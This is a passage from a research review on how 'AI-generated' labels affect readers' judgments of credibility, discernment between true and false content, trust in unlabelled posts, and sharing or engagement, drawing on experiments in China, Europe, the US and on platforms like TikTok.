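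The ratings in the main experiment, however, do not fit this explanation well. Lin and Zhang do not report the average for each kind of post, but their coefficients and the make-up of the sample allow a rough estimate. False posts without a label scored about 3.0 to 3.2, well above their scores in the trial and already at the middle of the scale. The label raised them to about 3.7 to 4.0, whereas a pull towards the middle would have left them where they were.

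False posts gained more than three times as much credibility as correct posts lost. If the pull had been towards the average credibility of the posts, wherever that lay on the scale, the gains and losses would have been roughly equal.

Readers may instead have stopped judging what a labelled post said and rated it by their opinion of AI, which fits the results better. Correct and false posts would then receive about the same score, as they did. That score would be fairly high in a sample that thought well of AI, and these participants averaged 2.47 on a five-point scale of negative attitudes. People with more negative attitudes should also give labelled posts lower scores, whether the posts are correct or false.

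The results only partly support this last prediction. In all four comparisons, for correct and false posts on each topic, the label had a less favourable effect among people with more negative attitudes. But the relationship was strong only for false posts about food, and for false posts about disease it was close to zero. Even among people whose attitudes were one standard deviation more negative than average, the label raised the credibility of false posts about food by 0.69 points.

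The label's wording may also have contributed. A notice that AI text "was detected" implies that somebody inspected the post, and some readers may have concluded that the inspection would also have caught anything false. This can't explain why correct posts lost credibility, however. An experiment could test the idea by comparing "detected as being generated by AI" with a plain "AI-generated".

### How much depends on a few posts

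The label had a much larger effect on posts about food than on posts about disease prevention. False posts gained 1.05 points on food and about 0.37 on disease prevention. Lin and Zhang do not report the second figure, but the overall effect implies it. True posts lost 0.31 points on food and 0.10 on disease prevention. The label therefore narrowed the gap between true and false posts by about 1.4 points on food and 0.5 on disease prevention.

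Each of these figures for false posts is based on only two posts. If one post about food was much more convincing when presented as AI-written, it could account for much of the result. Having many participants doesn't reduce this risk, because they all read the same posts.

Lin and Zhang tried to rule it out by re-estimating their model with an allowance for differences between posts, and the crossover remained. However, they report a single figure, for how much posts differed in overall credibility. The result would be undermined if the label's effect differed between posts, and a label can help one post and harm another even when the two are equally credible on average. Lin and Zhang also acknowledge that using only eight posts gave them little power to detect differences between posts.

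A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that the label's effect varies from one false post to another with a standard deviation of half a point. The standard error of the average over four posts is then at least

0.5 / √4 = 0.25

however many people take part. A gain of 0.71 points would still probably be real, but its true size could be anything from about 0.2 to 1.2. With 40 false posts, the same standard error would fall to 0.08.

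### Health texts without a crossover

*Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content Labels On Perceived Accuracy* (Li and Yang, 2024) reports a very similar experiment that found no such effect. It also recruited Chinese participants through Credamo, in April 2024, and used texts about health. Half of the 800 participants saw a yellow warning sign and the words "Content generated by AI" at the lower left of every text, and the other half saw no labels.

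Each person rated four texts of about 270 words: an accurate news item, an accurate advertisement, and a false version of each. The accurate texts came from the health pages of China's state broadcaster and from a rice brand, and ChatGPT wrote the false ones. The label was therefore wrong on the accurate texts, but participants could not have known this.

| | Accurate texts | False texts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
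| Without the label | 5.33 | 4.17 | 1.16 |
| With the label | 5.31 | 4.18 | 1.13 |

*Average perceived accuracy on a scale from 1 to 7, calculated from Li and Yang's results for news and advertisements.*

In Li and Yang's experiment, the label narrowed the gap between ratings of true and false content by 0.035 points (p = 0.73). The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published test statistic, runs from a narrowing of 0.24 points to a widening of 0.17. The largest narrowing in that interval is 4% of the scale's range, while the label in Lin and Zhang's experiment narrowed the gap by 23%. Li and Yang discuss whether the label might make misinformation more believable, but perceived accuracy rose by about 0.01 points.

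This null result calls for caution because Li and Yang did not check whether participants had noticed the label, and many of the German readers missed a similar note. But inattention could explain the difference between the two experiments only if fewer than about one in five of Li and Yang's participants noticed their label, even assuming that everyone noticed the red label and that it affected only those who noticed it.

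The two groups were also recruited one after the other, starting with the labelled group. If later recruits differed from earlier ones, that could bias the comparison. This is less of a problem for discernment than for average ratings, because a more trusting group would rate both true and false text higher, leaving the gap between them unchanged.

Li and Yang found a small effect in the same direction as Lin and Zhang's, but on a different measure, willingness to share. The label lowered willingness to share by 0.18 points for accurate texts and raised it by 0.10 for false ones (p = 0.008 for the difference). The other two outcomes they tested, perceived accuracy and a broader credibility score, showed no such pattern. The sharing result is a reason to test for the crossover again, but it does not confirm it.

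A purely cultural explanation of the crossover is unlikely, because both experiments used Chinese volunteers from the same platform in the same spring. The remaining differences are the texts, the label's wording, colour and position, and whether each reader saw both labelled and unlabelled items. Li and Yang's participants saw labels on all items or on none, while Lin and Zhang's all saw a mixture, which encourages readers to compare labelled items with unlabelled ones.

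In both experiments, the false texts scored higher than a small trial had suggested. Li and Yang also tried out their materials on 50 people, and their false texts scored more than a point higher in the main experiment than comparable ones had in the trial, while the accurate texts rose by much less. Small trials on this platform seem to be a poor guide to how convincing a false text will be, perhaps because people who judge many drafts in a row become more critical.

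### Readers who take the label as a verdict

The most careful test, reported in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, used images. Researchers at CISPA, a German information security research centre, and Ruhr University Bochum held focus groups, which ended in February 2025, and then ran a preregistered survey of 1,354 people in the United States and the EU. Participants judged whether the claims in 24 news-style posts, each a picture with a caption, were true or false. The researchers balanced true and false claims, and AI-generated and human-made pictures.

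A control group saw no labels. A second group saw "AI-Generated" in plain black and white on all the AI pictures. A third group saw the same label applied with some mistakes, so some AI pictures lacked it and some photographs had it.

This design can distinguish three possible effects of a label. It might remind people to think about accuracy in general, which would improve their judgement of every post. It might make them look more closely at only the labelled posts. Or they might treat the label as a verdict and answer "false" when they see it and "true" when they don't. Only the third effect would raise accuracy for some posts and lower it for others.

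| Post | Expected if readers take the label as a verdict | Found |
|---|---|---|
| False claim, AI picture | More accurate | More accurate |
| True claim, AI picture | Less accurate | Less accurate |
| False claim, human-made picture | Less accurate | Less accurate |
| True claim, human-made picture | More accurate | No detectable change |

*Accuracy in the two groups with labels compared with the group without.*

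Labels modestly improved people's judgment of false claims with AI pictures, raising the probability of a correct answer from 82.1% to 84.9%. But people who were shown labels were also more likely to reject true claims with AI pictures and to accept false claims with ordinary photographs.

If readers had followed the label consistently, these gains and losses would have cancelled out, because half of the labelled posts were true. The expected gain on true claims with photographs did not appear, so readers did slightly worse overall with labels. Sensitivity (d′) was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. For a reader who sees equal numbers of true and false posts and has no bias towards either answer, this means accuracy falls from about 59% to 58%, or roughly one extra mistake in every 100 posts.

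This drop was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046), and a study would need about twice as many participants to detect an effect of this size reliably. There is much stronger evidence that people treated the label as a verdict, whether or not it was correct, than that it made them worse judges overall. The labels made no measurable difference to how confident people felt.

Sandra Höltervennhoff, one of the two lead researchers, suggests that people react with general scepticism. Koltermann (2026), in *Transparency Is Not the Same as Truth*, quotes her as saying that people become "more cautious, but not necessarily more accurate". That describes the results for labelled posts, but it fits less well with the results for posts with human-made pictures, where people became more willing to believe false claims.

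The harm to true claims may be greater for pictures than for text. The researchers could not find enough real posts that paired an AI picture with a true claim, so they took false posts and rewrote the captions to make them true. Participants may have wondered why anybody would illustrate real news with an AI picture, whereas an AI-written summary of real news is much more ordinary. Text is still affected, though, since Altay and Gilardi found that true headlines lost about as much credibility as false ones.

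Readers seem to have interpreted the same label in opposite ways in two of these experiments. Many of the American and European participants took it as a sign that a claim was false, while Lin and Zhang's readers appear to have taken it as a mild recommendation. In both cases, readers gave weight to a label that was unrelated to whether the post was true.

### The average effect across studies

The International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a Swiss-based consortium of more than 500 researchers, published a meta-analysis of experiments on AI-generated misinformation in 2026. It combines 60 effects from 24 publications with 33,801 participants. According to the Social Science Research Council's *New Synthesis Report*, labels were associated with "modest average reductions in perceived credibility", but the effects varied widely with content type, label design and context.

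When effects vary this much, the average is a poor guide to what a particular label will do, and we can't dismiss Lin and Zhang's result just because it is far from the average. Valenzuela and Herasimenka (2026), both scientists at IPIE, write in *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods* that a badly designed label can have no effect or even backfire.

The average also combines process labels with harm labels, since Valenzuela and Herasimenka describe the labels as flagging content as AI-generated "or potentially misleading". Some of the reduction may therefore come from direct warnings not to trust the text.

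More importantly, discernment depends on how credible readers find true information as well as misinformation. The two Chinese experiments show why it matters to test both. Li and Yang would still have found no effect if they had tested only false texts, but Lin and Zhang would have reported a small penalty, much like Altay and Gilardi's, if they had tested only correct posts.

IPIE was more optimistic a few years earlier. Its *Strategies for Improving the Global Information Environment* (2023), a meta-analysis of 43 experiments from 18 articles, reported growing scientific consensus in favour of content labelling and corrective information. That report covered countermeasures to misinformation in general. The change of tone doesn't necessarily mean that fact-checkers' warnings have stopped working, since readers of an origin label have to draw for themselves a conclusion that a fact-checker's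 warning states outright.

Valenzuela and Herasimenka now favour informing people before they encounter misleading content, for example by briefly explaining how AI systems produce text and that they make mistakes. Such interventions reduced the credibility of misinformation by 0.17 to 0.43 standard deviations. But we also need to know how they affect the credibility of accurate content.

Explaining AI to readers in advance may have the same weakness as labelling its output. In one experiment, Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues showed people short videos about how ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney can produce either political disinformation or art. Afterwards, participants classified more online news items as false but were no better at telling which ones were false.

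### How the placement of labels changes the result

In all of these experiments, a label was about as likely to appear on a true item as on a false one. This is the right way to test whether a label makes people read more carefully, but it also means that relying on the label could not have helped readers tell true items from false ones.

On a real platform the two rates may differ, and even a uniform penalty can then change discernment over a whole feed. In the hypothetical feeds below, readers rate every labelled post 0.3 points lower, whether it is true or false. In the first feed, as in the earlier example, AI wrote more of the false posts than of the true ones, and the platform labels every AI-written post. In the third, careful publishers disclose their use of AI and most deceivers hide it.

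| Share of posts with a label | Fall in average rating of true posts | Fall in average rating of false posts | Change in discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of true, 60% of false | 0.09 | 0.18 | +0.09 |
| 30% of true, 30% of false | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 40% of true, 10% of false | 0.12 | 0.03 | −0.09 |

*Invented figures, assuming that unlabelled posts are unaffected.*

Labels can therefore help readers tell true from false, even though readers penalise true and false text equally. In the first feed, readers improve without reading more carefully, because the label falls more often on false posts. In the third, the same reaction makes them worse at this.

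If the crossover in Lin and Zhang's experiment is real and readers react the same way here, the first feed is the one where labels do harm. Labelling 60% of the false posts would raise the average credibility of false posts by about 0.43 points, and labelling 30% of the true posts would lower that of true posts by 0.06. Discernment would fall by almost half a point, and a more thorough labelling system would lower it further.

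The share of false posts matters too. About half of the items in these experiments were false, far more than most people see in an ordinary feed. With equal numbers of true and false texts, the uniform penalty in the earlier example leads readers to avoid nearly as many false beliefs as the number of additional truths they reject. If only 100 of 1,000 texts are false, readers avoid eight false beliefs but reject about 90 additional truths.

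People may also react differently to labels when falsehoods are rare. Lin and Zhang told participants that some posts would be incorrect, which prompts them to look for clues, and a red notice is an obvious one. Someone scrolling past mostly ordinary posts has less reason to treat a label as a clue to whether a post is true.

### A more decisive experiment

A replication of the crossover should begin with Lin and Zhang's eight posts, assign the label to each at random, and report the results for each post separately. That would quickly show whether the effect is general or comes from one or two texts about food. If the effect holds across the posts, the next study should use many more, say 40 true and 40 false, and have each participant read a random selection. These posts should come from several subjects, because health is the only one that both Chinese experiments covered.

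Researchers should preregister the analysis, with the difference between the label's effect on true posts and its effect on false posts as the main test. Otherwise, if they look at trust, credibility and sharing for several topics, they will find some interaction by chance. They should also allow the label's effect to vary between posts, which is more demanding than allowing the posts to differ in credibility.

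Some participants should see no labels, some should see them on every AI-written post, and others should see them on only some. In the mixed feeds, the researchers could vary the share of posts that are false and how often labels appear on true and false posts. If readers learn from experience, they should come to rely on labels in feeds where labels mostly mark false posts and ignore them in other feeds. Readers who react the same way in every feed are following a fixed belief about AI.

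Running the same carefully translated texts in China, Europe and the United States would directly test Lin and Zhang's cultural explanation. Valenzuela and Herasimenka note that the existing evidence comes overwhelmingly from the United States and Western Europe. The texts should also come from current models. GPT-4 wrote the science posts in 2024, and readers' opinions of what an AI is likely to get right may have changed in the more than two years since.

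## What labels do to text that carries none

No platform labels all the AI-written text it carries, so readers also have to decide how to interpret a missing label. In experiments with images, labelling some AI pictures made people slightly more willing to believe the unlabelled ones. The evidence on text is too imprecise to show whether the same happens with writing. Whether extra trust in unlabelled text is reasonable depends on how many AI texts escape labelling and whether deceptive authors escape it more often than honest ones.

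### The implied truth effect

The idea comes from research on fact-checkers' warnings. If a headline has no warning, either nobody has checked it or a fact-checker has found it to be true. Readers who give some weight to the second possibility will trust the headline more than they would on a site without warnings. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) named this effect in *The Implied Truth Effect* and showed with a Bayesian model that even a perfectly rational reader would react this way.

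How much more readers should trust a headline without a warning depends on how many headlines fact-checkers check. Suppose that half of all headlines are false and fact-checkers never make mistakes. If they check half of the headlines, a headline without a warning has a 67% chance of being true. If they check only one in ten, the chance is 53%.

In July and August 2017, Pennycook and colleagues had 5,271 Americans rate 24 headlines, 12 of them false. One group saw the warning "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" on six of the false headlines. On a scale from 0 to 1, the warning lowered the perceived accuracy of those six headlines by 0.032 (95% confidence interval 0.013 to 0.052). It also raised the perceived accuracy of the headlines without a warning by 0.011 (0.005 to 0.018), whether they were true or false.

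In a second experiment, in February 2019, 1,568 people said which headlines they would consider sharing. When most of the false headlines had "FALSE" stamped across them, willingness to share the unstamped false ones rose from 29.8% to 36.2%. In a third group, which also saw "TRUE" stamped on most of the true headlines, willingness to share unstamped false headlines was 26.9%. This supports the Bayesian explanation, because when both stamps are in use, an unstamped headline is one that nobody has checked. The share of participants who thought that unstamped headlines had been verified fell from 38.3% to 16.0%.

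Warnings that cover too few false headlines could therefore increase belief in false news overall. If W is the drop for headlines with a warning and U is the rise for those without one, the two effects cancel out when

share of false headlines with a warning = U / (U + W)

The second experiment's figures for false headlines give 6.4 / (6.4 + 13.7), or 32%, which is close to the researchers' estimate of about a third. The first experiment gives 26%. Both percentages assume that U stays the same as coverage falls. But readers who realise that fact-checkers examine few headlines should read less into a missing warning.

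### Labels on half of the AI images

In *There are lots of ways to label AI content*, First Draft asked whether labels on synthetic media might create an "implied un-manipulated effect". To test this, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, showed 877 German Instagram users 12 Instagram-style posts between 4 and 14 April 2025. Six posts contained AI-generated or AI-altered images, and six contained real news photographs. One group saw no labels, another saw "AI-generated" on three of the six AI images, and a third saw "Misleading" on three of them. Participants rated whether the event in each picture had really happened.

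| | Change in perceived authenticity | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI images labelled "AI-generated" | −0.27 | −0.42 to −0.13 |
| AI images labelled "Misleading" | −0.28 | −0.39 to −0.17 |
| All unlabelled images | +0.06 | +0.01 to +0.10 |

*Standard deviations, compared with the group that saw no labels.*

The rise for unlabelled images was about one fifth the size of the drop for labelled images. On the original 0-to-1 scale, the rise was 0.019 (0.006 to 0.031) and the drop was about 0.09. Even ignoring the uncertainty in the drop, the ratio could be anywhere from about a fifteenth to a third.

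The estimate may be slightly too low. Pawelczyk and colleagues describe exposure both as seeing a label at any point in the session and as having already seen one. The posts appeared in random order, so on average a quarter of the unlabelled images came before the first label. If the analysis counted those images as exposed, the effect on images after the first label would be nearer 0.025.

The consequences depend on which unlabelled images gained. Real photographs gained a statistically significant 0.024, while unlabelled AI images gained 0.011, which was not significant. The experiment was too small to show that these two figures differ. Taken at face value, they mean that partial labelling helped, because AI images, labelled and unlabelled together, lost about 0.04 on average, widening the gap between real and AI images by about 0.06.

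Some extra trust in unlabelled images was also justified. Half of all the images were real, but two thirds of the unlabelled ones were, so a reader who knew this and had no other information should have become 17 percentage points more confident that an unlabelled image was real. Participants' confidence rose by about two points on a comparable scale. They did not know the proportions and could also judge the images themselves, but there is no sign that they relied too much on the absence of a label.

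Other image studies found similar effects. In two experiments with 11,044 people, *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* found that partial labelling made unlabelled content seem more authentic. The CISPA experiment found more belief in false claims beside unlabelled photographs.

These results may not carry over to text, because an authentic photograph is evidence of an event in a way that a human-written sentence is not. Readers who correctly conclude that a person wrote an unlabelled article have learned little about whether it is true.

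### Tests with text

The closest equivalent for text is part of Altay and Gilardi's headline experiment of August and September 2023. One group saw the AI label on only four of ChatGPT's eight headlines, so the ratings it gave the other four can be compared with those from the group that saw no labels. The researchers did not preregister this comparison.

The comparison is too imprecise to show whether there was a rise. A rise as large as the one for images would be about 0.1 points on the six-point scale. Even the experiment's estimate of the label's direct effect, which used twice as many labelled headlines per person, had a margin of error of about 0.13 points. Reliably detecting a rise of 0.1 points would take at least three or four times as many participants. Detecting a rise one fifth the size of the label's direct effect on headlines would take nearly 30 times as many.

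Labels could also have the opposite effect and make readers suspicious of unlabelled text too, as the passage about AI may have done in the basic income experiment.

### The Replicant Effect

Readers may distrust AI writing mainly when they think they are seeing a mixture of AI and human work. Jakesch, French and colleagues (2019), in *AI-Mediated Communication*, found this in three experiments with Airbnb host profiles, conducted before ChatGPT existed. People had written all the profiles, so only the participants' beliefs about authorship varied.

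In the first experiment, 389 Americans rated the trustworthiness of ten hosts from 0 to 100. Half of them believed AI had written every profile, and the others believed the hosts had written their own. Both groups gave an average rating of 66.6. In the second experiment, participants heard that AI had written some of the profiles, but not which ones. The more strongly they suspected that AI had written a profile, the less they trusted the host. For hosts whose profiles had seemed trustworthy in earlier research, trust fell by 2.5 points for each step on a six-point scale from "definitely human-written" to "definitely AI-generated".

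Jakesch and colleagues called this the Replicant Effect, after the artificial humans in the film *Blade Runner*. Their third experiment used profiles that earlier raters had found typical of either AI or a person. One group thought that hosts had written all the profiles, while three groups were told that some were written by AI and some by hosts.

| What participants saw | Human-like profiles | AI-like profiles | Widening of the gap |
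|---|---|---|---|
| A mixture without labels | +2.2 | −0.9 | 3.1 |
| A mixture with labels | +2.0 | −2.4 | 4.4 |
| A mixture, after judging who wrote each profile | +0.1 | −4.9 | 5.0 |

*Points out of 100, compared with the group that believed hosts wrote every profile. Calculated from the published regression coefficients.*

The gap widened by a statistically significant amount in all three groups once the analysis accounted for some people being more trusting than others. It is less clear whether AI-like profiles lost trust or human-like ones gained it. In the group that saw labels, the gain for human-like profiles could be anything from −3 to +7 points, which is consistent with a considerable implied authenticity effect or none. These profiles also carried the label "regular profile", so even a clear gain would not have shown how readers react to a missing label.

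One explanation for the null result in the first experiment is that readers stop considering authorship when every text has the same kind of author. Another is that people rate things by comparison, so an AI-written profile doesn't seem worse when all the others are AI-written too. But trust can fall even without a mixture of human and AI texts, because an AI label lowered confidence in the basic income article when each participant read only one article.

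Later researchers often use the term "Replicant Effect" more loosely. *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms* (2024) defines it as a loss of trust between people when someone suspects that AI was involved, and cites examples from chats, online dating and email. That definition leaves out the mixture of human and AI writing, which matters most for labels. When some texts in a feed are labelled, readers can see that the feed is a mixture. Their trust in an unlabelled text should then rise or fall depending on how much AI writing they think the labels miss.

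### Suspicion without labels

Amazon reviews show how readers respond to books without an AI label. Between 28 February and 7 March 2026, Victor Dibia collected 863 one- to three-star reviews of 78 bestsellers for *Is This Book AI-Generated?*. An AI model then scored how strongly each reviewer suspected that AI had written the book. About 4.4% of the reviews expressed clear suspicion. The rate was 35.1% for books about generative AI (13 of 37 reviews). Gardening had the next highest rate of the eight categories, at 5.7%.

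These are rates among prominent critical reviews, so they don't show how many readers were suspicious. Books about generative AI may attract suspicion because more of them are AI-written, their readers know what chatbot prose looks like, or the subject makes people think of the accusation.

Some accusations of AI authorship have much better evidence than others. Dibia found that some reviewers used "AI-generated" as a general insult for shallow or formulaic writing. But for a few self-published titles, several reviewers independently pointed to specific signs, such as an author who did not seem to exist or pages of chatbot responses. These readers had usually found something wrong with the book before they distrusted it, whereas an "AI-generated" label can lower trust in an accurate article before anyone reads it. Reviews that alleged AI authorship also complained considerably more about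 shallow content than other critical reviews did. Suspicion of this kind might reflect quality better than a label does, though it is unfair to a human author who wrote a dull book.

The warnings are easy to overlook. The book with the highest rate of accusations still had 4.1 stars, although half of its critical reviews mentioned AI authorship. Readers also can't infer much from a lack of disclosure in this market. Dibia cites a study by Chakrabarty and colleagues of 14,419 self-published novels, in which none of the books that a detector flagged as having substantial AI text disclosed it.

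### When a missing label deserves trust

Readers can conclude from a missing label that a person wrote the text and that the text is true. One conclusion can be sound while the other is wrong. The table uses the same invented feed of 1,000 posts, of which 200 are false. AI wrote 60% of the false posts and 30% of the true ones, and the platform never labels human work as AI-generated.

| True AI posts labelled | False AI posts labelled | Unlabelled posts written by AI | Unlabelled posts that are false |
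|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 36% | 20% |
| 25% | 25% | 30% | 19% |
| 50% | 50% | 22% | 17% |
| 90% | 90% | 5% | 14% |
| 50% | 10% | 26% | 22% |
| 90% | 10% | 17% | 24% |

When the platform misses true and false AI posts equally often, a missing label justifies only a little extra trust. Raising the labelling rate for AI posts from zero to 90% cuts the share of unlabelled posts that are AI-written from 36% to 5%, but the share that are false falls only from 20% to 14%. The false share falls less because people wrote 80 of the false posts, and AI labels don't apply to those.

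In the last two rows, deceptive authors usually avoid the label. Readers who assume an unlabelled post is human-written are right more often than they would be without labels, but the post is also more likely to be false. That likelihood rises as honest authors disclose more consistently, because their accurate posts leave the unlabelled group while the deceptive ones remain.

By the odds formula, a missing label is evidence that a post is true only if the platform labels a larger share of all false posts than of all true ones. In this feed, AI wrote twice as large a share of the false posts as of the true ones, so the platform has to label false AI posts at more than half the rate at which it labels true AI posts. If AI wrote the same share of each, unlabelled posts would be less reliable than the average post whenever deceivers evaded labels more often than honest posters did.

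Readers can't see either labelling rate, but there is reason to expect that little AI text is labelled and that some writers evade labelling more than others. Copying a passage usually removes its label, and labels that rely on authors to declare their AI use will mainly appear on honest people's work. Some careless spammers will leave the labels in place, which reduces this imbalance. Because the EU exempts AI text that an editor has reviewed, an unlabelled article may also be both AI-written and carefully checked.

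Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest testing a "Human-made" label, modelled on the "TRUE" stamp that removed the implied truth effect. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* also argues for labelling human-made content. But fact-checkers had examined the headlines stamped "TRUE", whereas a "Human-made" label on text would usually rest on the author's word and would not certify that anything in the text was correct. The "TRUE" stamp also reduced willingness to share unstamped true headlines from about 41% to 35%. Honest writers who didn't use a "Human-made" label could lose readers' trust in the same way.

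## Whether labels change sharing and engagement

AI labels seem to reduce likes and clicks somewhat, but the evidence comes almost entirely from images, video and advertising. Most studies of labelled text asked people only what they would share. None of the studies of actual behaviour compared accurate posts with inaccurate ones, so they can't show whether labels reduce engagement with inaccurate posts in particular.

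### What people say they would share

In surveys about text, Altay and Gilardi's label made people less willing to share headlines, whether true or false, while Gallegos and colleagues found no significant effect on willingness to share their policy messages. For images, *Unspectacular Feed* reviews earlier research and concludes that a plain AI label has little effect on intended engagement, and that harm labels, alone or combined with an AI label, do more to discourage people from sharing misinformation. The main evidence for this comes from Wittenberg and colleagues' experiments.

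*AI Content Labeling and User Engagement on Social Media* (2026), by Freya Seeger, Michael Wessel and Christiane Lehrer of Copenhagen Business School, reports much larger effects. In two online experiments, 325 and 371 people viewed Instagram profiles whose images were labeled human-created, AI-enhanced or AI-generated. The outcome the researchers call "behavioral engagement" was a stated willingness to like, share or otherwise interact, according to the university's account (Sørensen, in *AI labels reduce social media engagement*).

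Emotional engagement fell most for emotional posts, such as an influencer's sunset. It was about 46 percentage points lower under the AI-generated label than under a "human-created" label, and 24 points lower under the AI-enhanced label. For informative posts, such as an explanation of a product, the drops were 27 and 13 points. These figures measure how people felt about the posts, not how many they would have shared. If the "human-created" label makes a post more attractive, adding an AI label to an ordinary unlabelled post would reduce engagement by less than these amounts.

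Wessel's explanation is that people use social media to connect with other people, so they mind most when a personal moment turns out to have no person behind it. If so, labels should reduce engagement with factual text less than with a holiday picture. A picture of a sunset loses much of its appeal if nobody saw the sunset, but other emotional content, such as a conspiracy theory, can excite readers whoever wrote it. Zhao, Zhou and Wang found that people had stronger intentions to share conspiratorial or partisan content even when they thought AI had produced it. Labels may therefore have the least effect on the spread of such content, which is among the content platforms most want to slow.

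When viewers learned only afterwards that AI had enhanced an emotional post, emotional engagement dropped by about 13 points less than when the label came first. The delay made no difference for fully AI-generated posts. News publishers should be wary of delaying labels. In *Perceptions of AI-generated news* (2025), an experiment with 997 people, an AI byline at the start did not significantly affect credibility, but revealing concealed AI use afterwards reduced it.

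### Simple and detailed disclosure

In *See, trust, and interact*, Chen, Lai and colleagues (2026) tested how the amount of detail in a label affects whether people intend to share a post. In June 2025, they showed 60 pupils at a high school in Henan, China, news posts with AI-generated images. Half of the posts had real news text and half had fake. One group saw no labels and another saw "Image is AI-generated". The third saw a longer label, which added a statement that the AI had learned from a large number of images and a request to "carefully discern".

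The longer label significantly reduced the intention to share, compared with no label (a regression coefficient of about −0.53). The short label did not significantly reduce it, but did reduce trust in the content. These results don't establish that detail discourages sharing, because a significant drop for only one label doesn't show that the two labels differ, and the longer label also contained a warning. With 54 usable questionnaires spread over three groups and many outcomes, some significant results could be due to chance.

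The image experiment by Chen, Wang and colleagues compared labels with one another more directly. Its 105 participants did not report engaging less with the images as the labels became longer, even though the longest label included a warning. They reported engaging more with low-stakes images than with high-stakes ones.

The Henan pupils also read chatbots' written replies to social media posts, and a short label identifying the account as an AI bot made them *more* willing to interact. Knowing that a machine is answering may make it easier to start a conversation, even if it makes people less likely to share a news post. Neither result shows whether labels affect responses to true and false content differently, and the estimate for news posts averages over both.

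### Likes and clicks on real platforms

The largest behavioural dataset comes from TikTok. In *Made with AI*, Carney, Riveros and Tully (2024) compared audience responses before and after TikTok made disclosure mandatory. According to a newsletter summary by Science Says, *"Made with AI" gets lower engagement*, the dataset covered 1,135,817 posts from 8,650 accounts, and likes fell by 7 to 8%. The material included video and images, some with text, but the researchers did not test text alone.

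A before-and-after comparison has to separate viewers' reactions from anything else that changed at the same time, including which posts the platform recommended. Carney and colleagues' eight preregistered experiments help with this, because disclosure reduced engagement in them too. The researchers attribute the loss to a weaker sense of connection with the creator, partly because viewers thought the creator had put in less effort. Disclosures that signalled more effort reduced the loss. Neither concerns about the quality of the content nor a general aversion to AI explained it.

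*The Impact of Realism and AI Disclosure on Virtual Influencer Effectiveness* reports a randomised field experiment with more than 1.8 million consumers. Disclosing that an influencer was an AI character reduced clicks on links and the number of people who watched at least three seconds of video. The reduction was greatest for the most realistic characters. But among people who had dealt with virtual influencers before, realistic characters with a disclosure drew more engagement than less human-looking ones. This suggests that some of the reduction comes from surprise and may fade. The disclosure also revealed that an apparent person didn't exist, which a label on a news summary rarely does.

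A third set of results comes from advertising. Patil and Rice's *Is that your best effort?*, published in June 2026, uses experiments and data from Meta across eight studies. MediaCat's *AI disclosure* reports that disclosing AI use lowered click-through rates by 2.23 percentage points. MediaCat does not give the original rate or specify whether the advertisements were text, images or video.

The proportion of clicks lost depends on the original click rate. A drop of 2.23 percentage points removes about 11% of clicks if 20% of viewers would have clicked, and about 45% if 5% would have. As on TikTok, people inferred from the disclosure that less effort had gone into the work, and the effect was stronger for handmade products.

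Experiments that ask people about their intentions probably overstate a label's effect in an ordinary feed, where many people never notice it. Wessel argues that many platforms deliberately make their labels easy to overlook, and cites Meta figures in which only about 0.006% of users engaged with AI labels. People can read a label without interacting with it, so the share who saw one may be much higher. The gap between experiments and ordinary feeds could narrow as labels become more visible, and YouTube announced more prominent ones in May 2026.

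### Newsletter sign-ups after an AI image

Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025), in *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, used a setting closer to real news. They showed 2,870 British adults the same real article from *The Conversation*, about the June 2025 protests in California, with either a news agency's photograph or a closely matched AI image. Only the picture and the line beneath it varied, so the study is about AI images rather than AI-written text. Participants could then request the outlet's weekly newsletter, and afterwards they said whether they thought the picture was AI-generated.

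| Picture | Thought it was AI-generated | Asked for the newsletter |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph, no credit | 47.2% | 36.5% |
| Photograph, agency credit | 42.9% | 39.3% |
| AI image, no label | 45.8% | 37.0% |
| AI image, AI label | 51.6% | 37.2% |

None of the differences in newsletter sign-ups was statistically significant. Signing up was only slightly more of a commitment than ticking a box about intentions, since the newsletter was free and the researchers never sent it.

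The label hardly had a chance to change behaviour, because it raised the share of people who thought the AI image was AI-generated by only 5.8 percentage points. Adena and colleagues estimate that people who thought so were about 10 points less likely to want the newsletter. Even if that belief caused the whole difference, the label would reduce sign-ups by only

0.058 × 10 ≈ 0.6 percentage points

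With about 700 people in each group, the margin of error for the label's effect is about five points. The experiment therefore can't rule out a relative reduction as large as the one on TikTok.

The paper claims that AI images raise demand by about 10 points when people fail to recognise them and lower it by about 10 when people do. The evidence for this is much weaker than it sounds, because the researchers divided participants by whether they had identified the picture's origin correctly. Among those who were wrong, people shown the AI image thought it was real, and people shown the photograph thought it was AI-generated. Among those who were right, the beliefs were reversed. In both groups, demand was about 10 points higher among people who thought they had seen a real photograph, so the AI image appears to raise demand in the first group and lower it in the second.

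The researchers also did not assign those beliefs at random, so someone who already distrusted the outlet might both refuse the newsletter and suspect its picture. A separate analysis used only the change in belief produced by the randomly assigned label. It found lower ratings of the outlet's quality, but its estimate for sign-ups was too imprecise to support a conclusion.

One participant who saw the label under the picture wrote, "I assume the whole article, not just the photo, is AI generated." A publisher's label on one part of a page can evidently change what some readers believe about the rest, including text that a person wrote.

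### Choices about labelled text

Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026), in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, analysed two decisions that 34 laboratory readers made about news text. The readers could spend a token to see each article's source, and at the end of each session they said whether they would subscribe to the fictional outlet.

Without a disclosure, 17 of the 34 readers said they would subscribe. In the group that saw detailed disclosures, only four of 18 said they would after reading articles written largely by AI. One-line disclosures had little effect overall. Readers spent tokens on 31% of the articles without a disclosure, 42% of those with a one-line disclosure and 46% of those with a detailed one.

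More checking would be valuable even if trust did not change, because readers who look up a source can find out whether an article is sound. But everyone read the articles without disclosures first, and the researchers had told participants that tokens were limited, so some may have saved them at the start and spent them later. Eight said they had used a token because they had reached the last article. Participants also cited interest in the topic more often than trust as a reason for checking.

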